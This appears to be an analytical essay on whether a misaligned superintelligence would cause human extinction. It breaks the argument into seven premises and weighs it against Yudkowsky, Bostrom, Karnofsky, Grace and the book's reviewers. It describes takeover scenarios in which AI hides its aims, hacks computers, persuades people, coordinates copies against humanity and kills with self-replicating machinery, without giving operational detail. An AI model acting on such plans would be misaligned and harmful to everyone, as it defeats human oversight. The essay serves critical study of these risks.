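# The step from superintelligent AI to human extinction

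## What exactly does the argument claim?

Several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think that AI could kill every human being. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever all signed a one-sentence public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, goes further and gives extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. Others of equal standing think this is nonsense. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (quoted by the philosopher Adam Bales in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*).

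In its shortest form, the argument is that somebody builds a superintelligent AI system, its goals turn out to be wrong, it takes over, and everyone dies. People dispute both whether anybody will build such a system and whether its goals would be wrong. Even if the answer to both is yes, there is still the question of how the system would kill eight billion people, which many versions of the argument pass over quickly. Arguments about AI generally leave a lot unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that 76% of 1,943 conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. About a third of the causal premises, the ones of the form "this will lead to that", were unstated.

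### The terms

Superintelligence here means an AI system, or a group of its copies, that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. This is more demanding than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. MIRI's definition is wider and includes economic and military capacities as well as scientific ones. Including military superiority in the definition assumes much of what the argument needs to show, whereas the narrower definition leaves open whether greater intellectual ability would give an AI power.

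A misaligned system has goals that its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project, who bears ants no malice but will flood their anthill if it is in the valley.

In a takeover, AI systems seize power from humanity as a whole. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses a stricter definition, in which the systems end up with effectively all power and did not get it by paying or trading with people in deals the systems largely kept. Under this definition, a system that came to own nearly everything through honest trade would not have taken over.

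Disempowerment means that humanity loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Bales distinguishes three meanings of the word: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which they leave people unable to build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which they remove all human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement is closest to the sense used here, and it could happen even if humanity were well fed and comfortable.

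Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that also covers any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the philosophical literature argues about existential catastrophe, following Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did the most to set out the worry. An argument can therefore establish that superintelligent AI would cause an existential catastrophe without showing that anyone would die.

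### How takeover, disempowerment and extinction come apart

Redwood Research describes an AI takeover that some humans survive. The AI systems hold all the power and expand their industry until it boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere, but they care very slightly about people, so they keep some alive in a shelter. Redwood's author thinks that some humans would more likely than not survive a takeover, and roughly guesses that the chance of extinction would be 25%.

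Disempowerment can happen without a takeover. Bales describes a world that uses AI in more and more places until the world becomes too complex for people to understand or steer. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint that treats the endpoints separately, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add that handing decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep a realistic way to take those decisions back.

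Extinction can also happen without an AI takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes the danger of misaligned goals from that of accident and misuse, and illustrates the latter with a new and highly lethal pathogen that people create with AI's help. If such a pathogen killed everyone, no AI would need to have held power. Humanity would still have lost its say over the future, since, as Bales puts it, "nonexistence typically precludes influence". Extinction therefore entails disempowerment, but humanity could be disempowered without going extinct.

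There is a question of timing as well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a modelling paper, sets the moment of takeover at $t = 0$ and treats extinction as a separate hazard $m(t)$ that runs from then on. The probability that humanity survives until time $t$ is

$$M(t) = e^{-\int_0^t m(s)\,ds}$$

and humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is the integral of $M(t)$ over all later time. If the hazard is zero, takeover never leads to extinction. If it is a constant 1% a year (an invented figure, for illustration), humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a century, about a 5% chance of lasting three, and an expected lifespan of a hundred years. Stranger cases exist. When the probability of survival falls off like $1/t$, extinction is certain in the end and yet the expected lifespan is infinite. So the claim that takeover leads to extinction is incomplete until somebody puts a date on it.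 Redwood Research does: it counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, and it leaves out the case where people freely choose to stop existing.

### Why very different goals would favour power

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation of why a system with some odd goal, about chess or chemistry or company revenue, would want power over people. It is the thesis that power, resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so very different agents would seek them. Bales defines power roughly as whatever helps many sorts of agent pursue many sorts of objective, which makes the thesis nearly a truism. His example is money, which is useful for a great range of purposes. More of it is usually more useful, so there is no obvious point at which a goal-driven system would have enough. MIRI makes the point with Stockfish, the leading chess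 program, which captures its opponent's pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates them. The further claim that a given system will act this way is not a truism. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether power becomes worth having depends on the system and the constraints around it. The thesis also compares only having power with lacking it, and leaves out what a system would have to risk or give up to seize power from eight billion people.

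### Where the step to extinction sits

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote down the case as she had met it in countless conversations, before listing the holes she saw in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Her outline has three parts:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed, in that it pushes the world towards particular outcomes.
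2. The outcomes that such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they would be capable of taking control of it from people.

The step to extinction is in part 3, where Grace gives two possible routes. AI might destroy humanity rapidly, either through extraordinary inventions and scheming or because a mind only slightly better than ours could find some highly destructive idea. Or it might gradually gain control of the future, because greater intelligence lets it gather power and resources more easily than people can. Grace mentions destruction only in the rapid route. The gradual route ends with AI systems in control, and something further would have to happen for anyone to die.

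Part 2 also contains part of the step to extinction, which is easy to miss. A system whose goal is something as bad as an empty universe, and that can achieve it, seems like one that will leave no people alive, but having such a goal goes far beyond misalignment. A system counts as misaligned if its idea of fairness differs from its makers' in ways they would reject, and Grace argues that some differences of this kind must be tolerable, given how much people's values differ from one another's. Even if a superintelligence is misaligned, it takes a separate argument to show that its goals favor a world without humans.

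Grace also runs her outline with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, their goals are not quite human goals, and they do things that no individual could. Few people expect them to kill everyone. She considers three replies: humans make up a corporation and can rein it in, corporations are not smart enough, and they are not coherent enough. The first two concern power, not goals, so whoever relies on them is putting the weight on part 3. (Her "superhuman" is a lower bar than superintelligence, incidentally. It means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and some of her objections lose force against anything much stronger.)

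### The seven premises

Spelled out, the passage from a misaligned superintelligence to human extinction needs something like the following.

1. Superiority: the system and its copies are more capable than the rest of the world together.
2. Starting position: it can turn that ability into resources and force, although it begins with no rights, money or body.
3. Motive to seize power: it gains more by seizing power than by complying with people or trading with them.
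4. Failed resistance: people and other AI systems do not stop it in time.
5. Self-sufficiency: it can run, repair and replace its own hardware and energy supply without human labour.
6. Lethal means: something within its reach would kill everyone, people in isolated places included.
7. No sparing: it kills everyone or lets them die.

Takeover requires premises 1 to 4. It also requires self-sufficiency, but only if the system's power is to last without people. A system that ruled through human engineers and power-station crews would still have taken over, and it would have a strong reason to keep them alive. The premises about lethal means and no sparing are needed only for extinction.

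Premise 1 does not follow from the definition of superintelligence, because a system can beat the best human at every task and still be weaker than all humans working together with their institutions, factories and other AI systems. The premise may also be stronger than a takeover requires. Small groups have seized whole states by surprise, and perhaps a system weaker than the rest of the world could do the same on a larger scale. Anyone who argues this way can assume less about the system's superiority but has to assume more about the failure of resistance.

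As for premise 2, AI systems today lack the legal standing to own property, make contracts or sue. Grace imagines a world in which capable systems pursue all sorts of goals but gain little power because they own no property, earn no pay and are widely distrusted.

Premises 6 and 7 are demanding because they concern the death of everyone. A disaster that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million alive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically eliminate all humans, who live far apart in very different circumstances and can sometimes adapt. In their view, an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Premise 7 is a separate claim because a system that could kill everyone might not do so, and a system that never set out to kill anyone might let people die from the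 heat and waste its industry produces.

The list is in logical order, which need not match the order of events. Redwood Research notes that killing a large share of the population might be a convenient way to take over, in which case the AI would use the lethal means while people still hold power.

The list is a reconstruction, and authors divide the argument differently. MIRI splits it into two claims, that a misaligned superintelligence will be motivated to do things that wipe out humanity and that it will be able to. "Motive to seize power" and "no sparing" fall under motivation, most of the rest falls under ability, and "self-sufficiency" has no heading of its own. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AI systems might seek power, whether they might obtain it, and whether catastrophe could follow.

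Several of the most careful versions do not include extinction as a separate step. Dung's first two premises in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* concern whether people can and will build AI capable of disempowering humanity, so the phrase "capable of" covers superiority, starting position and failed resistance. His conclusion is permanent disempowerment, with extinction as one example. Joseph Carlsmith's much-cited argument, as tabulated in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), moves from power-seeking to permanent human disempowerment, and then to the claim that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Both of these final steps could be true even if every human lived to old age. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) lists loss of control over the future, the disenfranchisement of all humans and extinction as alternative ways in which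 a takeover could be a catastrophe. An author can argue for catastrophe without saying which of these would happen, but claiming that everyone dies also requires defending premises 6 and 7.

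## Has the step to extinction been argued in full?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded the organisation now called MIRI, probably did more than anyone to spread the idea that a superintelligence would kill everyone. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection, is the classic early version of the argument (Yudkowsky, 2008). Much of the chapter is about how a program's goals could go wrong and how fast its intelligence might grow, while part of one section is about the death of everyone.

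He imagines a system that has worked out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and gets somebody to mix the vials that come back by courier, producing a crude molecular machine that can build better ones. He guesses that this would take about a week, or by his reckoning 19,500 years of thinking for a mind a million times faster than ours. The system then has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things atom by atom and can copy itself. It can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. In the chapter's best-known line, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else", so people die unless the goal specifically provides for them.

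Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was speculative, and wrote that with 19,500 years to think he might find a better way. One reason he gave for crediting the system with almost unlimited power was that this is a conservative assumption for somebody designing a safe AI, because if the system would hurt you given magic, the design is wrong whether or not it ever gets magic. The assumption is sensible for engineering, but it is no evidence that a real system would have such power. An engineer can design a bridge to hold a thousand lorries without expecting a thousand lorries to cross it.

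Elsewhere in the chapter he makes fun of people who reason that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. They jump from what it could do to what it will do, without asking why it would want to. (Vladimir_Nesov and Grognor's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* is a page about this passage on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI.) It would be the same mistake to jump from "could kill everyone" to "will kill everyone". The line about atoms supplies the missing motive, though perhaps a weak one. Yudkowsky later gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of premises, which Caplan (2016) published with his replies. The list treats leaving people alive as an opportunity cost, and opportunity costs can be very small. All human bodies together weigh less than a ten-trillionth as much as the Earth,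 so the argument has to rest mainly on something other than their atoms, such as the land and air that people need.

Bostrom gave the step more structure in *Superintelligence*, which describes a takeover in four phases. First, human researchers do most of the work of improving the system. Second, it becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself very quickly. Third, it hides its aims while it makes a long-term plan and gathers resources, perhaps by hacking computers or persuading people to act for it. Fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom suggests that it might begin this last phase by wiping out humanity with self-replicating weapons it had already spread around the world. It might also make the Earth uninhabitable without targeting people, by covering it with solar panels, reactors and factories.

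He did not want readers to rely on the details. He thinks we can foresee, even without knowing how it would happen, that a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, at least if it has no intellectual peers and nobody has arranged effective safety measures beforehand. Those are large conditions, and they assume much of what has to be shown for "failed resistance". Two chapters later he argues for extinction directly, in about a paragraph: the first superintelligence may shape the future, its goals could easily have nothing to do with ours, it would want resources, and people are made of resources and depend on them. He concludes that humanity could easily go extinct quickly, but says the reasoning still has loose ends.

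In the same year, MIRI published *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* on LessWrong. The post notes that any takeover requires some way for a system that lives in a computer to gain control of physical resources. It gives Yudkowsky's protein story as the classic example and asks the public for other examples, preferably ones that scientists would find plausible within 15 years and that make little use of advanced nanotechnology. MIRI thought people could do a lot of reasoning about takeover without a specific scenario, but that concrete scenarios would help with preparation and would probably motivate people more than abstract arguments.

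One commenter called the post a request for scary stories because it set no assumptions about the level of technology or what the AI wanted. Another parodied such stories with one set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone faster than any human clerk. The point was that in these stories the AI alone uses a technology that everyone would have by then. That criticism has held up fairly well. Good protein-structure prediction arrived in 2020 with AlphaFold, a specialised program from the company DeepMind that biologists use as a tool. However, designing working molecular machines is a much bigger task than predicting how a protein folds.

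The request also covers only routes to "controlling substantial physical resources" or manufacturing ability, not how anybody would then die. People survive in several of the routes that commenters offered: the AI blackmails humanity into obedience with hidden pathogens, founds a country so well run that it becomes a world monarchy, or gives such good advice that everyone follows it.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

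Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2025, in a book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. In the early chapters, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training they do not understand, and that the resulting systems will want strange things. In the fifth chapter, they argue that a superintelligence with strange wants would kill us. Three later chapters describe a fictional AI that escapes and takes over, and in the chapters after that, they argue that nobody is on course to prevent such an outcome.

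The fifth chapter gives "no sparing" much more space than it had before. Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that a system with alien purposes would not happen to make a future full of flourishing people, any more than we would happen to build our houses with a prime number of stones. "In a sense, that's all there is to it," they write, but they then answer five objections: that humans might be useful to the AI, that it might trade with us, that it might want some altered kind of human, that it might keep us as pets, and that it might not care enough to kill us.

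The comparison explains why an indifferent system would not set out to create a flourishing humanity, but humanity already exists. A house with a prime number of stones keeps that number until somebody has a reason to rebuild it, so the argument works only if the system has a reason to rebuild the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest three possible reasons. The system might want the oxygen for something else, run so much machinery that the waste heat kills us, or want to make sure that nobody builds a rival AI. The first two require the system to build and run industry on a planetary scale.

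The table shows the main way each text handles each premise. "Argued" means the text gives general reasons to believe the premise, "illustrated" means it shows the premise coming true in a story, and "assumed" means it does neither.

| Premise | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | argued | argued | argued |
| Starting position | illustrated | illustrated | illustrated |
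| Motive to seize power | assumed | argued | argued |
| Failed resistance | argued briefly, from speed | illustrated | illustrated, partly argued |
| Self-sufficiency | illustrated | illustrated | illustrated |
| Lethal means | illustrated | illustrated | illustrated, partly argued |
| No sparing | a few sentences | about a paragraph | a chapter |

The stories in all three texts rely heavily on one invention, some kind of microscopic self-replicating machinery that lets the system act in the world, do without human workers and kill everyone. If a superintelligence could develop such machinery quickly, then "starting position", "self-sufficiency" and "lethal means" are all plausible. Otherwise each needs its own argument, which the stories do not provide.

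### What the reviewers contested

The book's reviewers disagreed about where its argument was thin. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the American online magazine The Argument, identifies three premises that the book states and defends at length: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. The review also identifies two premises that the book relies on but barely argues for: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well without also giving it long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

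Neither of these concerns the step from a misaligned superintelligence to extinction. On that step the reviewer mostly agrees with the book, though she prefers her own comparison to the book's. In hers, a parent who finds superglue on the floor and all over a five-year-old's hands easily works out what happened, and humanity's plans to contain a superintelligence would be about as good as the five-year-old's. This is a vivid argument for superiority and for failed resistance. But because parents start out with the house, the money and the car keys as well as better judgement, it gives less support to the claim that the system "could destroy humanity", which combines at least five of the seven premises.

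The review in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security, comes closer. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. On the second question, he mainly argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Every obstacle the AI overcomes in the book's story is also a place where people could have stopped it, for example with better security at AI companies and biology laboratories. He grants that a superintelligence could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for a system only moderately smarter than we are. He does not ask separately whether a system that had overthrown humanity would kill everyone.

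Clara Collier does notice that gap in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She says that people who work on AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, and adds in brackets that whether this would lead to extinction "is more controversial". Her main complaint is that the book needs a fast takeoff, in which AI goes abruptly from below human ability to far above it, but has only two sentences on the subject, both in the introduction. If progress is gradual, people will get more than one chance to learn how to make AI safe, and a single system is less likely to be able to defeat everyone else. She also thinks the fifth chapter treats its conclusion as obvious, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to resent having to defend it.

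*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a LessWrong reply (IABIED stands for the book's title), disputes the point about speed. It argues that the book's story was deliberately written so that the AI cannot improve itself very much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost power. The book also allows for thousands of superhuman systems instead of one. On whether people would get several chances, the reply compares superintelligence to an asteroid that they have one shot at deflecting. A miss kills everyone, however much they have learned from earlier spacecraft, because the problem is "global, lethal, and irreversible".

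I think the reply is right that gradual progress does not refute the book. People could have years of warning and still build something they cannot control. But whether a superintelligence would be "lethal" is in dispute. We know an asteroid of the right size would kill people because we know what impacts do, whereas a superintelligence would kill people only if several further things were true of it. The reply also defines the "it" of the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, which makes takeover true more or less by definition. It quotes another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, whose outline of the book has extinction follow from four earlier points "and maybe other reasons". Those points cover alien minds, training, the desire for power and having only one chance, but not how the system would keep itself running.

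The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object instead that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that a superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, the "orthogonality thesis", is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The first premise requires general intelligence, the broad ability that lets people step back from a problem and see it in a wider frame. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end. An agent with general intelligence, they say, could also step back from its goals and ask whether they are worth having. So either the word has different meanings in the two premises and the argument is invalid, or it has the same meaning in both and one of them is false.

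This charge would be serious if reflecting on a goal tended to improve it. But a system might understand that people consider its goal monstrous and still pursue it, since being able to reflect on a goal doesn't by itself give the system a reason to drop it. The charge is also weaker here because we have already assumed that the system is misaligned. Kraus's distinction between intelligence and power is a stronger objection, since a system can count as superintelligent without meeting the premise of superiority.

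### How people make the argument aloud

Podcasts also provide evidence of how people reason about this. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, used 491 episodes released between 2018 and early 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their results and produced a final version. The models labelled every premise as a fact, forecast, definition, causal claim or value judgement, and filled in premises that the speaker had left out. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

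Of the conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, and 106 of those were pessimistic. The researchers had the models group chains that relied on the same mechanism. The largest pessimistic group, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, has the label "Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity", and its reasoning goes like this:

1. AI systems become vastly more capable than people and pursue goals that are not aligned with human welfare or survival.
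2. They pursue those goals by seeking things like self-preservation and resources.
3. Most possible goals have no place for humans.
4. So a sufficiently capable misaligned AI competes with humanity, overrides it or displaces it, "causing extinction or catastrophic harm".

Nothing between the third and fourth steps explains how the system gets resources, why resistance fails, what kills people or who runs the power stations afterwards. The fourth step also does not require extinction, since "catastrophic harm" would satisfy it. The list summarises 14 chains, so an individual speaker may have said more, and podcast guests are not a random sample. A separate group of 7 chains does include self-sufficiency, with machines that can copy themselves and operate independently replacing humans as the dominant species.

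The optimists also say little about this step. They argue in only one chain that AI could not cause extinction because it would depend on human infrastructure and would die out if civilisation collapsed. Their most common argument, which appears in 10 chains, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The researchers find that when optimists and pessimists contradict each other about existential risk, about two-thirds of the conflicts start from causal claims and forecasts, and far fewer start from values or present facts. So the two sides agree that extinction would be terrible and disagree about cause and effect, but they rarely discuss most of the links examined here.

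### The chess reply

People who believe the argument have a standard answer when asked exactly how everyone would die. If you play chess against a far stronger player, you can't predict their moves, but you can predict that you will lose. If you could predict the moves, you would be as good as your opponent. On this view, asking for a detailed story is a mistake, and finding a hole in one shows very little.

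The reasoning is sound for chess, and players can even put numbers on it. Under the usual rating system, a player who is rated $d$ points above an opponent should on average score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Nobody needs to know which opening the stronger player will choose. And it is true that knocking down one story of AI takeover leaves countless others standing. Critics who treat the protein story as the whole argument are making it too easy for themselves.

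But we can trust the formula because it fits the results of an enormous number of rated games. No such record exists for superintelligence against humanity, so the argument has to rely on analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army would certainly win, but because it already has better weapons, not because its soldiers are cleverer. A superintelligence would have to get its weapons first. Humanity's dominance over other animals is a better comparison, because it does owe a lot to intelligence. But that dominance took our species a very long time to achieve, and it didn't require other animals' cooperation to keep our brains running, whereas a superintelligence would at first depend on people for its electricity.

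Chess players also start with equal pieces. If the best player in the world has only a king, anyone with a king and queen who has learned the standard checkmate will win. The analogy cannot settle the question of starting position, which is whether a superintelligence starts with something like a full set of pieces or something like a bare king. Chess also has fixed rules, and their absence in the real world could help either side. People could cut off the power or bring in other AI systems, which no chess player can do. A superintelligence could find moves that we do not know exist, as a wolf has no idea what a gun is, so our failure to think of a winning plan for it should not reassure us much. This gives some support to "failed resistance", provided that the system is already far ahead. The analogy fits the superiority premise best, but it shows only what would follow from superiority.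 It gives no evidence that the system would be superior, whether through better thinking or through sheer numbers, which Holden Karnofsky has argued could give the advantage to AI systems no smarter than us.

The chess analogy is weakest on what happens to the loser. Yudkowsky used it in the 2008 chapter to discuss how to program a system to aim at a result without dictating its moves. He added that you can predict the consequences of a player's actions provided that you know and understand the player's goals. Everyone knows what a chess player is trying to do, but by assumption we don't know what a misaligned superintelligence wants. We can predict that it will get what it wants, but we can't conclude from this that people will die unless we already know that what it wants is incompatible with their survival. In chess, one player's win is the other's loss by rule, but as Bales has argued,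 AI systems could hold great power without leaving people powerless.

Chess has nothing that corresponds to self-sufficiency, either. A chess program can beat the world champion while relying on people for its electricity. The pieces need no repairs and the game ends at checkmate, so it never matters whether the winner could survive without the loser. Chess also has no counterpart to the question of lethal means, which is whether anything within reach could kill people in every remote valley and on every island. If such a means exists, a better player is more likely to find it, but it may not exist. Winning at chess also doesn't require taking all the pieces, and many games end in checkmate with most of the loser's pieces still on the board.

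## Could an AI system be more capable than all of humanity?

A chess program has to beat one opponent at a time, whereas under the premise of superiority, a misaligned superintelligence and its copies would face eight billion people who already have armies, laboratories, power stations and discoveries accumulated over thousands of years.

Grace uses two invented people to show how much that inheritance matters. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average person in present-day America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from what other people have discovered, built and organised, and very little from his own intelligence. By the same reasoning, an AI with human-level intelligence and nothing else would be about as powerful as Alice. Her other example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand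 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of his time, joined it. By her reckoning, anyone who expects a single machine slightly smarter than a person to make better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Some kinds of work do not add up like this. Suppose, as Grace does in a footnote, that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Then humanity as a whole cannot solve a 10 either, and the first AI that can has overtaken all of humanity even if it is only slightly better than the best person. Building a weapons industry is mostly work that adds up, but finding the one idea that makes a weapon possible may not be.

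### Better, faster or more numerous

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A system might think better than people, as people think better than chimpanzees. It might think much as people do but faster. Or it might consist of a large number of minds working together.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) say that nobody has defined "better" thinking well. They suspect it would emerge from enough speed and numbers, and they doubt that a second leap is possible beyond the one that separates us from other animals. They argue from the theory of computing. Very simple machines differ in what they can compute, but all machines past a certain threshold can compute the same things, and the limit is then the resources of the whole system. Language, printing and the internet may have put humanity past a similar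 threshold. But this result ignores time. A person with a pencil could in principle work through a chess engine's calculations by hand, but would run out of time before making a move.

Better thinking also helps only where there is room to improve on human performance, which Grace calls headroom. There is none in noughts and crosses. She guesses that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, and even a brilliant forecaster probably couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than we do. She sees more headroom in tasks like mental arithmetic, which people do by clumsy methods, and in contests, where an advantage keeps its value as long as the opponent keeps competing. A struggle for power is a contest, so limited headroom is a weaker objection there than for, say, curing diseases.

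The same computers can be used to run more copies of an AI system or to run each copy faster. Roughly speaking, hardware that runs ten copies at ordinary speed could instead run one copy ten times as fast. Extra copies help when the work can be divided among them, while extra speed also helps when it can't.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, but no better.

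1. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it.
2. So whoever trained it can use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies do valuable work, which pays for more hardware, and they research ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Their number grows into the billions.
4. A population with human-like skills that rivals humanity in numbers and resources could defeat it, if it tried.

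The second step is a simple calculation. If training took $C$ operations and each copy needs $c$ operations per second, the number of copies that the same amount of computing can run for a year is

$$N = \frac{C}{c \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}}$$

where the last figure is the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky used $C = 10^{30}$ and $c = 10^{14}$, which gives about 320 million copies (he rounds to 300 million). He compares this with the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, which it exceeds more than a hundredfold, and with the world's working-age population, of which it is 5 to 10%. Copies do not sleep, either. A copy that runs all year puts in over four times the hours of a person with a full-time job, so in hours worked, 320 million copies would match about 1.4 billion people.

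The inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparison with living things. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. His training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing power developers would have in 2036, the date he assumed for human-level AI. He points out that the report's central assumptions would give an even larger population, at a later date. Oddly, the formula implies that the harder human-level AI is to train, the more copies there will be on the first day.

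The answer varies a great deal with the inputs:

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{30}$ | $10^{14}$ | 320 million |
| $10^{30}$ | $10^{15}$ | 32 million |
| $10^{27}$ | $10^{14}$ | 320,000 |
| $10^{27}$ | $10^{15}$ | 32,000 |

Two changes since 2022 lower the starting number. Many developers now expect human-level systems well before 2036, and a system that arrives earlier will probably come from a smaller training run. Developers have also found that models do better if they reason at length before answering, so each copy's work takes more computation.

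We can also check Karnofsky's figure against the computing power that language models need. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so the computing power used to train a model can generate about three tokens for every token it was trained on. If the training text had 30 trillion tokens and each copy produced ten tokens a second (round numbers, for illustration), the same computing power could run about 290,000 copies for a year, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. This suggests that the first population might be the size of a very large company, far smaller than a civilisation, although the estimate leaves out training by trial and error, which takes more computing power and so would raise the number of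 copies.

The argument then depends on how fast the number of copies grows. Going from 300,000 copies to five billion, the number of people of working age, takes about 14 doublings. If new hardware and better software together doubled the number of copies every six months, this would take seven years. That is fast by historical standards, but long enough for people to notice and to learn from smaller incidents, and Grace argues that a long period with a modest amount of AI labour would improve humanity's chances. But Karnofsky's copies are only as capable as people, and we are assuming a superintelligence. Each of its copies might do the work of many experts, so far fewer than five billion could match humanity.

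### Would the copies be on the same side?

Karnofsky assumes, rather than argues, that the copies would work together. He asks readers to suppose that people build AI systems which "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and considers what would happen. In a footnote, he suggests that they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other.

The AI systems could communicate by email, but they would also need a common aim and some reason to trust each other. Copies of a single model could plausibly share an aim because they have the same parameters. If one copy concludes that a takeover is worthwhile, others in the same position will probably conclude the same. But copies can still have conflicting goals, for example if each wants to finish its own task or to be the one that survives. Systems from different companies would have even less in common. A method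 that lets one AI system check what another really wants could help them trust each other, but it would be just as useful to the people who oversee them both.

Karnofsky argues that the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans are what matter, in reply to the objection that no single system could dominate if many companies and governments had AI. This is true only if nearly all the AIs are on the same side. Grace lists three kinds of AI labour that must also be subtracted from the total: labour not directed at any goal, labour spent on tasks people assigned, and labour that serves the system's own goals in some way other than seizing power. If 1% of 300 million copies joined a takeover, that would be three million, and some of the rest might be helping to stop them.

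### What the measurements cover

Researchers have measured individual AI systems much more thoroughly than populations of them. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. It also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

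The growth is very fast, and it undermines any claim that AI systems can only do short, simple jobs. But 16 hours is two working days for one person, and a model that fails half the time is not dependable. The Manhattan Project took something like 600 million working hours. People divided it into pieces that would take hours or weeks, and then had to check the pieces and fit them together. METR's measure covers pieces of this kind, but it gives little information about whether thousands of AI agents could run the whole project.

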